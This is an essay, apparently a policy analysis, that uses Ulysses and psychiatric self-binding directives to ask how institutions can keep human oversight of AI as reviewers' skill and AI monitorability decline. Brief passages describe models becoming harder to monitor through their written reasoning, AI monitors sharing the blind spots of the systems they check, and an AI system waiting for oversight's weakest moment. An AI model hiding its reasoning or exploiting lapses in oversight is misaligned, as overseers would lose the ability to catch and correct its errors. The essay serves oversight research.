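# Binding commitments to human oversight of AI when the ability to supervise declines

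## Why an overseer would bind itself in advance

Human oversight of AI means that people check the work of AI systems and can correct or stop them. It depends on people being able to tell when that work is wrong, and some researchers expect this ability to decline as AI systems take over more of the work, including much of the checking. An institution that foresees such a decline can try to set rules in advance that will still bind it when its own judgement has weakened. People in other fields have long asked whether this is possible. Psychiatrists face the question when patients ask for treatment they know they will later refuse, and constitutional lawyers face it when legislatures try to bind their successors.

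Suppose a regulator reviews the safety evidence for new AI models before companies may release them. Today its staff read the test results themselves, rerun some of the tests and occasionally catch a mistake. They expect that in five years the evidence for a single model will run to millions of pages, and that they will work from summaries written by an AI system, perhaps one much like the model under review. The head of the agency could write a rule now that no model may be released until human staff have repeated a sample of the tests with their own tools. She would have to decide when the rule takes effect, who may waive it and whether a statute should back it. Someone would also have to hold her successors to the rule when a minister wants a quick approval and the summary is reassuring, and those successors might fairly question her right to bind them.

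The agency expects to lose *supervisory capacity*, the ability of people and institutions to detect, without relying on the AI being judged, that an AI system's work or conduct is wrong, and to act on it in time. An agency that can find faults only by asking the system under review does not have this capacity. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an effective reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens next. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. In five years the imaginary agency would have the same organisation chart, authority and power to refuse, but it would have lost the time and the usable evidence.

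The overseer wants to keep an *oversight rule*, which reserves a decision, check or stop to humans. One example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the article requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Most of these requirements depend on a person's own understanding and judgment, which a law cannot supply even if it gives her a stop button. The rule is also not hard to change. The duties for one large group of high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them until December 2027.

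### Ulysses and the mast

A *precommitment* is a step someone takes now to rule out a later choice, or attach a penalty to it, because they expect to choose badly later. The standard illustration comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (Samuel Butler's 1900 translation). The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song, so he tells his men to bind him more tightly if he begs for release, stops their ears with wax, and has them tie him to the mast. When the song begins, he signals to be freed, and two of the crew tighten his bonds. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

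The Sirens tell Ulysses that whoever listens to their song goes on his way "not only charmed, but wiser", and the Dickinson College Commentaries point out that they promise the kind of knowledge that bards deliver elsewhere in the poem. Similarly, the regulator's successors will want the AI summaries because the summaries will be useful and often right.

*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) restates the political theorist Jon Elster's strict definition of precommitment. A person commits herself if acting now removes at least one of her later options and adds none, and if binding herself takes less effort and fewer resources than taking the preferred action later without help. Ulysses meets this test because binding himself removes the option of steering for the island. A public agency rarely meets it, because its successors can usually amend the rule, ignore it or ask parliament to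 repeal it. The agency can realistically hope only to make those options slow, public and expensive.

Verbeek thinks Elster asks for too much. People make plans because they have little time to deliberate and make mistakes at the last minute. Once made, a plan gives them a reason to carry it out and resists reconsideration unless new information arrives. On this account, a decision can bind without any external constraint. But the exception for new information is a problem for an overseer of AI if that information reaches her through AI summaries, because the source she had reason to distrust could then supply the grounds for dropping the plan.

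Later in the same book, Homer describes a commitment made without ropes. Ulysses makes his crew swear not to kill the sun-god's cattle. They keep the oath while their grain and wine last, but contrary winds hold them on the island for a month and the food runs out. While Ulysses is asleep, Eurylochus persuades the others that drowning is better than starving. They eat the cattle, and all of them die at sea. Eurylochus had reliably tightened the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, but at that time his ears were full of wax and he wasn't tempted himself. A company's published promise to pause its AI development, such as the one Anthropic made and later changed, is more like the crew's oath than the ropes.

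### Weak will, lost ability and unnoticed loss

The story compresses several ways of choosing badly, and they call for different remedies.

Someone with a weak will knows the better course and takes the worse one. The head of the agency sees that the evidence is thin and approves the model anyway, because the minister wants the investment. Governments are as prone to this as individuals, according to the University of Oxford's announcement of the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* on self-binding. Its examples include leaders who print money before an election or impose tariffs to please domestic lobbies. With AI, the pressure may come from competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms that keep strict human oversight will probably fall behind firms that cede control to AI systems. Taking away the tempting option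 works well against weakness of will, because the overseer still understands the rule and can recognise a breach.

Loss of ability is harder to guard against, because a commitment can restrain overseers but cannot give them skills they lack. If the agency binds its successors to "review the evidence carefully", they may do so sincerely and still pass a dangerous model. A commitment against lost ability therefore has to rely little on judgement at the time of the decision. It might block release by default until staff have repeated certain tests, or reserve a budget for people who practise the work without AI help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points to a similar design, which restricts what can happen without additional authorisation and directs reviewers' attention to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. The drawback is that a default that needs no judgement will also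 hold up models that a capable reviewer would have passed.

A person can also lose decision-making capacity without knowing it. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. When he is well, he understands his illness clearly. During mania, he said, "you think that you are well" and that everyone else has the diagnosis wrong. In mania, loss of capacity is closely linked to loss of insight, so the patient is badly placed to report the problem.

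Something similar can happen to a competent official. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a human check stops being useful once the human treats the AI's suggestion as a decision beyond challenge. The official may not notice that this has happened. She reads the AI's summary, finds nothing to object to and signs. She takes a long run of agreement as evidence that the summaries are good, but it could also mean that she no longer notices the errors. In that case, a commitment that takes effect only when the overseer reports her own decline will never take effect, which is why the choice of *trigger*, the event or finding that activates the commitment, matters so much.

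Writers on medicine have often used one term, "Ulysses contract", for commitments that guard against these different failures. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts have been proposed for people with addictions, who may know quite well that they are giving in, and for people entering mania. It adds that the patient will most likely be legally competent when such a contract takes effect. Gergel and Owen reject contracts that bind competent patients. In their model, anyone who still has *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about the particular decision and to express a choice, must be free to cancel.

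A change of mind may also not be a failure. Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark can predict that his preferences will change, but he would be foolish to take a vow against it, because he has no reason to think that his 16-year-old self will judge the matter worse. Ulysses does have such a reason, even though he cannot be sure that his later judgement will be wrong. The head of the agency likewise needs grounds for thinking that her successors will be worse placed to judge than she is, not just that they will disagree with her. If AI summaries become accurate and people can verify this independently, a rule against relying on them would be as foolish as Mark's vow.

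### From a patient to a society

Medicine has a written version of the commitment in this story. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, define a *self-binding directive* as a psychiatric advance directive (a statement, made while well, of how a person wants to be treated in a future crisis) with a clause consenting to involuntary admission and treatment under specified conditions. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. P wanted this kind of arrangement because, in his experience, doctors always stepped in too late. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the reasons that 565 people with bipolar disorder gave for their views. Of these, 82% supported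 self-binding, and most of the supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. The respondents came from a charity's mailing list with a response rate under 6%, so the figure is weak evidence about patients in general. Of the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 held that their thinking when unwell was valid, as in Mark's case.

A society that writes oversight rules for AI resembles P in some respects and departs from him in others.

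| | Ulysses or a patient | A society overseeing AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of binding | While judgement is sound | While people can still judge much AI work | Yes |
| Grounds for expecting trouble | A goddess's warning, or many past episodes | Forecasts and early signs | In part |
| Who carries the burden | The person who chose it | Later officials and citizens, many of whom had no say | Strained |
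| Course of the decline | An episode | Possibly slow and lasting | Strained |
| The crew | Stays sound | May decline as well | Badly strained |
| Afterwards | Recovery, and a chance to approve or object | Perhaps no recovery | Badly strained |

P has been admitted twenty times, so he can list his own warning signs, among them fast speech, irritability and "bible-bashing", and he knows what follows them. A society facing the loss of its ability to supervise AI has never been through such an episode and would have to guess at the signs.

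Binding an overseer in advance also requires deciding whose earlier wishes count. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew can answer easily, because Ulysses told them that morning exactly what he would say at the mast and how they should respond. A parliament in 2035 that is bound by a commitment from 2026 can object that it never gave the order, and that the earlier parliament was a different group of people with worse information.

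The comparison with Ulysses is weakest on the crew. His plan works because the men who hold the ropes cannot hear the song. For a regulator, the crew's role falls to courts, auditors, legislators and journalists, all of whom may come to depend on AI systems of the same kind. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of decline to spread. They argue that companies that gain from replacing people with AI will press for policies and attitudes that favour it, and that firms and individuals will invest less in human skill as human work loses its value. The resulting loss of influence, they argue, could be effectively irreversible. They reason from incentives and do not measure how fast any of this happens, and some institutions may well resist these pressures. But someone who designs a commitment cannot assume that its enforcers will stay independent, and has to specify who they are and what will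 protect them from the same decline.

Recovery also matters because it lets the patient judge the decision. Gergel and Owen report that patients often regain capacity about a month into a manic episode and can then say whether binding them was right. This *retrospective endorsement* does much to justify the practice, and the patient can rewrite the directive for next time. If supervisory capacity never returns, nobody will be able to give that approval or correct a badly drawn rule. The overseer would also stay bound indefinitely, whereas Ulysses expected to be released once the ship had passed the island.

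### Earlier uses of the comparison for AI

In a LessWrong post, Lukas Egger compares AI to the song that tempted Ulysses, since it offers enormous rewards but carries existential risk. He calls for a "Ulysses Pact" in which people would choose their limits while they still can, so that they keep the benefits and avoid the danger. His analogy is about temptation, so it fits weakness of will much better than a lost ability to supervise. He asks how people might design such binding decisions but does not propose a design.

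*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a layer of governance above an AI system that decides which objectives the system may pursue, with a channel through which humans can revise the layer's rules. Chang uses Odysseus to argue that this channel must sometimes refuse revisions. If the future reviser has been predictably captured by their surroundings, refusing the revision protects their agency. Chang calls this "value binding" and extends it from a future self to a future institution. The argument gives a reason to protect some rules against later change, and it implies that an official with every formal power may be the wrong person to obey.

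Chang does not explain how anyone would know whether an institution's governance is legitimate. He offers a test with three conditions: proper procedure, real accountability and no signs of capture. But he concedes that legitimate governance is hard to identify in a captured institution, and that he has neither formulas for the scheme nor empirical validation of it. The regulator's problem is also broader than capture, because her successors may be honest, independent and accountable but still unable to follow the evidence.

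*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes an argument about timing without mentioning Ulysses. It recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition to more capable and independent AI, because the AI would have the greater bargaining power if they were built later. Those devices would bind the AI to future terms, whereas the agency wants to bind its own successors. Successors who wanted to abandon the commitment could cite only their own changed judgement, not a stronger opponent's bargaining power.

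All of this is suggestive, but neither Egger nor Chang specifies what would trigger the commitment in a real institution, who could cancel it, or who would enforce it against an overseer who sincerely believes she no longer needs it.

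## How the ability to supervise AI declines and how it can be kept up

The regulator's reviewers may become worse at finding faults because they stop practising. In this *absolute decline*, a reviewer given the same file as five years ago catches fewer of its errors. In *relative decline*, her skill holds steady, but she misses more because the models' work has become longer, faster or harder to follow. An agency can experience both at once, but they call for different remedies. Practice can restore skill lost through disuse, while relative decline may require changes to the AI systems or limits on their use.

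Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Absolute decline makes the overseer less able to identify errors, while relative decline makes the errors less detectable. An agency that notices its staff missing more errors cannot tell from that alone which kind of decline has occurred. It could find out by testing them on old files with known errors. If they do as well on those as reviewers did five years ago, the errors in the new files have become harder to detect.

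### Skill lost through disuse

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the less its human operator practises, and the less ready the operator is to take over when the system fails. The closest test of this idea with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer, such as adenomas. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

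*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres then used the AI on some dates and not on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations with those from before the AI arrived. In the three months before, 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

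The study is observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, and doctors find fewer adenomas in younger people. But more of the later patients were men, in whom doctors find more. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were about 31% lower after exposure to AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. She also points out that the researchers did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were working faster.

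Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Doctors who had got used to a marker on the screen may have searched less actively without one. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was running. Such a change of habit would still make doctors worse at supervising the AI, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The result is also weak evidence that doctors missed more serious disease, because they found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the AI was introduced as before.

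A later trial in Norway found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found almost no difference between the first and last phases. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The researchers had expected doctors to learn something lasting from using the AI, but they did not find that either.

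The Norwegian result weakens the case for deskilling but does not rule it out. The trial counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in detecting smaller growths, and the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland suggests that any decline there was in detecting less serious ones. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing access to the AI. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of detection ranges from a 24% decrease to a 12% increase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also interprets that study as reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and lists seasonal variation and trends over time among the other possible explanations. The evidence from medicine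 is a good reason to keep measuring how people perform without AI, but nobody could use it to predict how fast an agency's reviewers would decline.

Airlines have used automation for longer, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites simulator evidence that pilots who rely on it keep their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Both findings are discouraging for a regulator, because its reviewers do almost entirely cognitive work and cannot count on long experience to preserve their skills through years without practice.

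Supervising AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, may be particularly likely to weaken a person's ability to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them, and it keeps asking for approval, so users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Beginners who delegate their work to agents may never acquire the knowledge they would need to intervene. Mitchell and her co-authors also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight can shape later AI systems, because developers commonly train them on human feedback.

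Their position paper draws together other people's studies and describes some of the evidence as early. Much of the evidence concerns people who trust a system too much while using it, which Gan and Gan distinguish from lost competence. A reviewer who defers to her tool and one whose competence has faded look the same in daily work, because both sign the file. But only the first may still be able to find the error without the tool.

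### AI work that becomes harder to judge

The evidence for relative decline comes from tests of the AI systems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible during AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

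Many monitoring methods rely on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) increases how much models can work out without writing their reasoning down. Later training can increase their control over what the written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The regulator's staff could then learn less from that reasoning even if they were as skilled and careful as before.

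AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, says that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. But it identifies more than twenty ways they could degrade, and warns that some of this degradation could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties. The experts disagreed about important parts of the forecast, including whether models that reason in a hidden internal state will replace those that reason in text.

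Developers already use AI to cope with the volume of AI activity they have to monitor. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), they typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another. This helps as long as the monitor does not share the faults of the system it monitors. If it does, its alerts do not give the people who rely on it an independent check, however many it sends.

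Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the economics of this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Firms find it profitable to use unverified work, and they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

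In the same model, a profession's ability to supervise AI can also decline in absolute terms, even if no individual in it gets worse. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs also stops training the experts who would later check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them. They argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the systems have the same blind spots.

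This is a theory, and it depends heavily on the assumption that verification will remain limited by human time. In some fields it isn't. For example, a small, well-understood program can easily check a formal mathematical proof that no person could have written. But the assumption seems reasonable for the regulator's work, because the regulator can rarely get evidence in that form. No one can state as a theorem that a model will behave safely in a hospital.

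### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Catalini and colleagues describe a whole economy, while Gan and Gan model a single organisation and show why it may let its staff's skill decline even though it can foresee the problem. In the regulator's case, the automated checker would be the AI system that reads the safety evidence and flags what looks wrong.

The model adds up three sources of evidence about a possible error: what anyone could notice without special training, what trained staff can notice, and what the automated checker contributes. Gan and Gan measure all three in units of *d*′², the square of a standard index of how well someone can tell errors from sound work:

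*d*′² = baseline + staff skill + checker

With the false-alarm rate (the share of sound work that reviewers wrongly reject) fixed at 5%, the probability of catching an error is Φ(*d*′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The baseline is 0.25.

Additional evidence eventually brings diminishing returns. In the illustration, the organisation with the weakest checker keeps a staff skill of 5.12. With that checker, which contributes 2.25, cutting skill to 0.48 would lower detection from about 87% to 53%. With a strong checker, which contributes 16, the same cut would lower detection only from 99.9% to 99.3%, because the checker already catches almost everything that the staff would find.

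Keeping staff skilled also costs money. They lose 15% of their skill in each period unless they practise or train, and practice means doing by hand some work that a machine would do faster. The organisation weighs this cost against the errors that more skill would prevent. When its checker improves, the last hours of practice prevent too few errors to justify their cost, so the organisation cuts them. The table shows the results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

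| | Weaker checker | Intermediate checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Staff skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected with the checker | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After five periods without it | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
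| After ten periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the stronger checker, the organisation catches nearly all errors while the checker works, but misses nearly four in five when it first fails. People with no special training would miss 87.4% of errors. The staff then start to rebuild their skill, and after ten periods they are about six points behind the organisation with the weaker checker.

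The managers in this illustration foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every error, so they are neither careless nor short-sighted. Over a long history, the organisation with the stronger checker misses fewer errors overall, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weaker checker. But its failures are concentrated in the interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other organisation misses 23.0%. For many businesses this would be a good trade-off. It looks much worse to a regulator if one dangerous model, approved during an interruption, can do more harm than years of smaller mistakes.

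An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and it detects 23% of errors instead of 50% at the start of an interruption. A public agency may well be in this position, since an unsafe model mostly injures people who are not on its staff and whose losses do not come out of its budget.

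The percentages come from a simulation with parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Nobody has yet measured the whole chain from a better checker to less practice to lower detection in a real workplace. The argument also requires the checker to be a substitute for people. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and an organisation that buys one may have reason to train its staff more. In the model, an interruption begins only when someone recognises that the checker has failed, so if the regulator's AI summaries become unreliable and nobody notices, its staff will not start retraining. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers, which could expose an unnoticed failure.

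### Rules that keep people in practice

Regulators in some industries require staff to keep their skills in practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot may not serve on a type of aircraft without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

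Such practice floors are a form of precommitment suited to a loss of skill that people do not notice in themselves. P, the patient with bipolar disorder, could not report his mania because he felt well. A reactor operator who has logged only four shifts loses active status even if they feel competent. The rule applies while the operator is still good at the work, so it does not depend on anyone noticing a decline. It also protects the skill, which an instruction to review carefully cannot do.

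Gan and Gan note that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. They suggest that an organisation could copy the reactor rules by requiring reviewers to do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take a regular test without AI, and return under supervision if they fall below the minimum. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Simulations can replace some of the lost routine work, provided that people learn as much from them.

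An agency could also set a *detection floor*, which requires its staff to be able to catch a stated share of a specified kind of error whenever the checker fails. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a 50% floor requires a skill of 2.46, a 90% floor 8.31 and a 99% floor 15.5. The agency can set a floor without estimating how often the checker will fail, which helps when failures are rare and it has few on record. A floor also helps against an attacker or AI system that waits for the weakest moment, because it applies on every date. It protects only against the kinds of error it specifies.

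Staff skill must be above the floor on the day the checker fails, because it will keep declining until new training takes effect. Suppose the agency needs a skill of 1 (in whatever unit it uses), staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have an effect. Staff then have to make four decisions using their existing skill.

| Decision | Starting skill of 1 | Starting skill of 1.372 |
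|---|---|---|
| When the checker fails | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The starting figure is the floor divided by the share that survives three periods, or 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372, so the agency needs a reserve of about 37% above the floor. If training took eight periods to take effect, the starting figure would be about 2.09, more than twice the floor. A promise to retrain people once problems appear does not help with decisions made before the training takes effect.

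The agency can reduce the reserve it needs in several ways. Trainees already partway through a course will add to the supply of reviewers, and manual work during the interruption may slow the loss of skill. Reviewers can also flag work more readily. In the illustration, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises the weakest organisation's detection rate at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no additional skill. At the extreme, the agency can stop approving anything until the checker is working again. This is realistic for a regulator deciding on new models, though ministers and companies will dislike the delay. It is much harder to do with systems that hospitals or power companies already depend on, so the agency would need its largest reserve there.

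Gan and Gan also calculate how much a skill floor of 50% adds to each organisation's cost per period. It adds nothing for the two organisations with less informative checkers, because they already keep enough skill to meet it. For the organisation with the most informative checker, it adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701, or about 15%. The total is still far below the 1.203 for the organisation with the intermediate checker.

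As the checker improves, the floor on manual practice costs more and looks less necessary. It costs even more for an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm, at 0.190 per period with the strongest checker. After years of near-perfect detection, an official who proposes to abolish manual practice can point to savings and has no recent failures to explain. The floor is therefore most likely to be repealed in the years when staff would lose their skill without it, and an agency that can abolish it by internal memo may not keep it for long.

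### Hours and skill

People can meet a practice rule without keeping much of their skill. Such rules require a set number of shifts, landings or reviews, and a bored reviewer can finish her quota of unaided reviews without thinking hard about any of them. The landing rule may also target the wrong skills, since landings exercise a pilot's manual control, which seems to last fairly well, and may give less practice in the cognitive skills that fade sooner.

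The experience of American aviation regulators supports part of this objection. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots maintained their manual skills and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually. It was even less able to measure what pilots gained from the practice. The audit is a stronger argument against voluntary encouragement than against binding minimums, which at least produce a record that an inspector can check.

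Headcounts can be misleading in the same way. Between 2024 and 2025, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, more than doubled its list of reviewers, while submissions rose by 60%. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle on average. An AI regulator could hire many junior reviewers and still have too few people able to settle difficult cases.

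The obvious answer is to test skill directly, as the reactor rules require each year. Naturally occurring errors may be too rare for this, so Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in work that someone has already verified. In AI research, these could include a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that has leaked into a model's training. Examiners must also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

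Tests of reviewers' skill can miss a slow decline. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish staff who would catch half of the errors from staff who would catch 90%. It cannot reliably detect the loss of skill over a single period. To do that, the agency would have to use many more cases, pool the results of many reviewers or wait longer between tests. Practice minimums make up for part of this weakness, because they keep people practising even when the tests are too imprecise to show whether their skill is declining. Tests and practice minimums work better together than alone, but the agency should set the required hours according to how much practice the tests show people need.

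### Whether upkeep can answer relative decline

Even if the agency does all this and its reviewers stay as good as they are now, the models' errors may become harder to see. Gan and Gan do not work through this case, but their formula allows for it, because *d*′ also depends on how strongly an error shows up in the evidence. In the organisation with the intermediate checker, staff catch 50% of errors on their own. If the errors become half as visible and the staff keep all their skill, they catch about 21%. They would need more than four times as much skill to get back to 50%.

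Upkeep can therefore offset a small relative decline, but it soon becomes impractical against a large one. The agency might manage to double its reviewers' skill with more training and better specialists, but it is unlikely to double it every few years as the models improve. Gan and Gan acknowledge a harder limit, which is that their framework does not protect against errors beyond human evaluation. No amount of practice will help reviewers catch an error that no person could recognise even with unlimited time.

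A detection floor is still more useful here than a practice floor, because a log of shifts would look the same whether or not the work had become harder to judge. Scores on a test that uses current work would fall, which would reveal the relative decline but not reverse it. But the examiners must know the right answers, and they can plant only errors that they can think of. Once the models' typical mistakes are ones that no human would imagine, reviewers could keep passing the test while missing the mistakes that matter.

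The agency has more to gain from rules about the AI systems when the decline is relative. AISI says that developers can take steps now to preserve the channels that oversight currently uses. A regulator could, for instance, refuse models whose reasoning its staff cannot inspect. It could also restrict models to tasks whose results people can check by other means, and accept that some useful work will go undone. Both rules still require skilled staff, who must judge whether the written reasoning still reflects what a model does or whether an independent check is really independent. An agency whose staff have stopped practising would have to rely on the model for these judgements.

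## How self-binding directives work in psychiatry

A regulator can slow the loss of its reviewers' skill by keeping them in practice, but someone who expects to become manic despite her medication has no similar option. She has to write instructions while she is well and rely on other people to carry them out. Psychiatrists, lawyers and patients have worked on this problem since at least the early 1980s. Their experience shows that such a commitment has no effect unless many people do their part.

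Helen is an imaginary 44-year-old who runs a bakery in south London with her sister. She has had three manic episodes in twelve years. During the last one she stopped sleeping, leased a second shop and spent the bakery's savings on ovens, and doctors detained her only after the money had gone. According to a 2023 announcement from Ruhr University Bochum, compulsory admission requires a risk of significant harm to health, but the social and financial damage often begins earlier. Helen wants treatment to begin before she reaches that threshold.

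### Writing the directive

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first published case report of a self-binding directive in use. It describes a woman in south-east London, given the name Jessica, who had lived with bipolar disorder for decades and was about to start a job she did not want to lose. Helen's story follows the same course. A single case can show that this course is possible, but not how often patients complete it. The researchers chose Jessica partly because she had a crisis during the study and wanted to publish her story.

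Helen first drafts the document with a facilitator from outside her clinical team. She then goes through it with her psychiatrist, the facilitator and her sister. In the pilot project that Jessica joined, drafting took an average of 38 minutes and the review 78, just under two hours of clinical time in all. Jessica's document took several weeks to finish, and she valued the time to discuss it with friends and family.

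In the document, Helen lists the signs that she is becoming manic: she sleeps for less than four hours, telephones suppliers at night and draws up plans for new shops. She asks her sister and her doctors to arrange an assessment for compulsory admission when they notice these signs, even if she objects. She names the drugs that have worked before, sets a maximum length of treatment and asks her sister to look after the bakery's bank cards. The pilot's template also has a section on how the patient thinks, talks and behaves when she can no longer make decisions about treatment, and another on what is likely to go wrong if she isn't admitted. A doctor who has never met Helen can compare her condition with both sections.

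A person can use a self-binding directive to refuse treatments as well as request them. Jessica refused electroconvulsive therapy. She also advised against the antipsychotic olanzapine because it made her gain weight and she knew she would stop taking it when manic.

English law presumes that an adult has decision-making capacity unless someone shows otherwise, so Helen could write down her wishes without an assessment. Her psychiatrist assesses her capacity anyway and records the result, because Helen may later challenge the document. Jessica's team had postponed a drafting meeting because she was depressed and, although she still had basic capacity, found it hard to imagine recovering. When she later became manic, she argued that she had written the whole document while depressed and that clinicians should ignore it. They could answer her with the psychiatrist's assessment and a note she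 had written in her own words after the depression lifted. A regulator's successors might similarly argue that its rule was made in a panic about AI, and a record of the evidence available at the time would help to answer them.

Helen's sister knows the warning signs better than anyone, but she owns half the bakery and would gain from an early admission. van Melle et al. (2023) interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert in the Netherlands, where self-binding directives are legally enforceable. One of the psychologists recommended involving both a relative and a professional, so that each can check the other's influence on the patient. The psychiatrist therefore spends part of the meeting alone with Helen.

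### Finding it and acting on it

The clinic stores the directive in Helen's electronic record, with an alert so that staff know to read it in a crisis. Her family doctor and her sister have copies, and another is in a London-wide database. Eighteen months later she stops sleeping, and her sister rings the crisis line. The person who answers has never heard of Helen and has to notice the alert, open the document and believe it.

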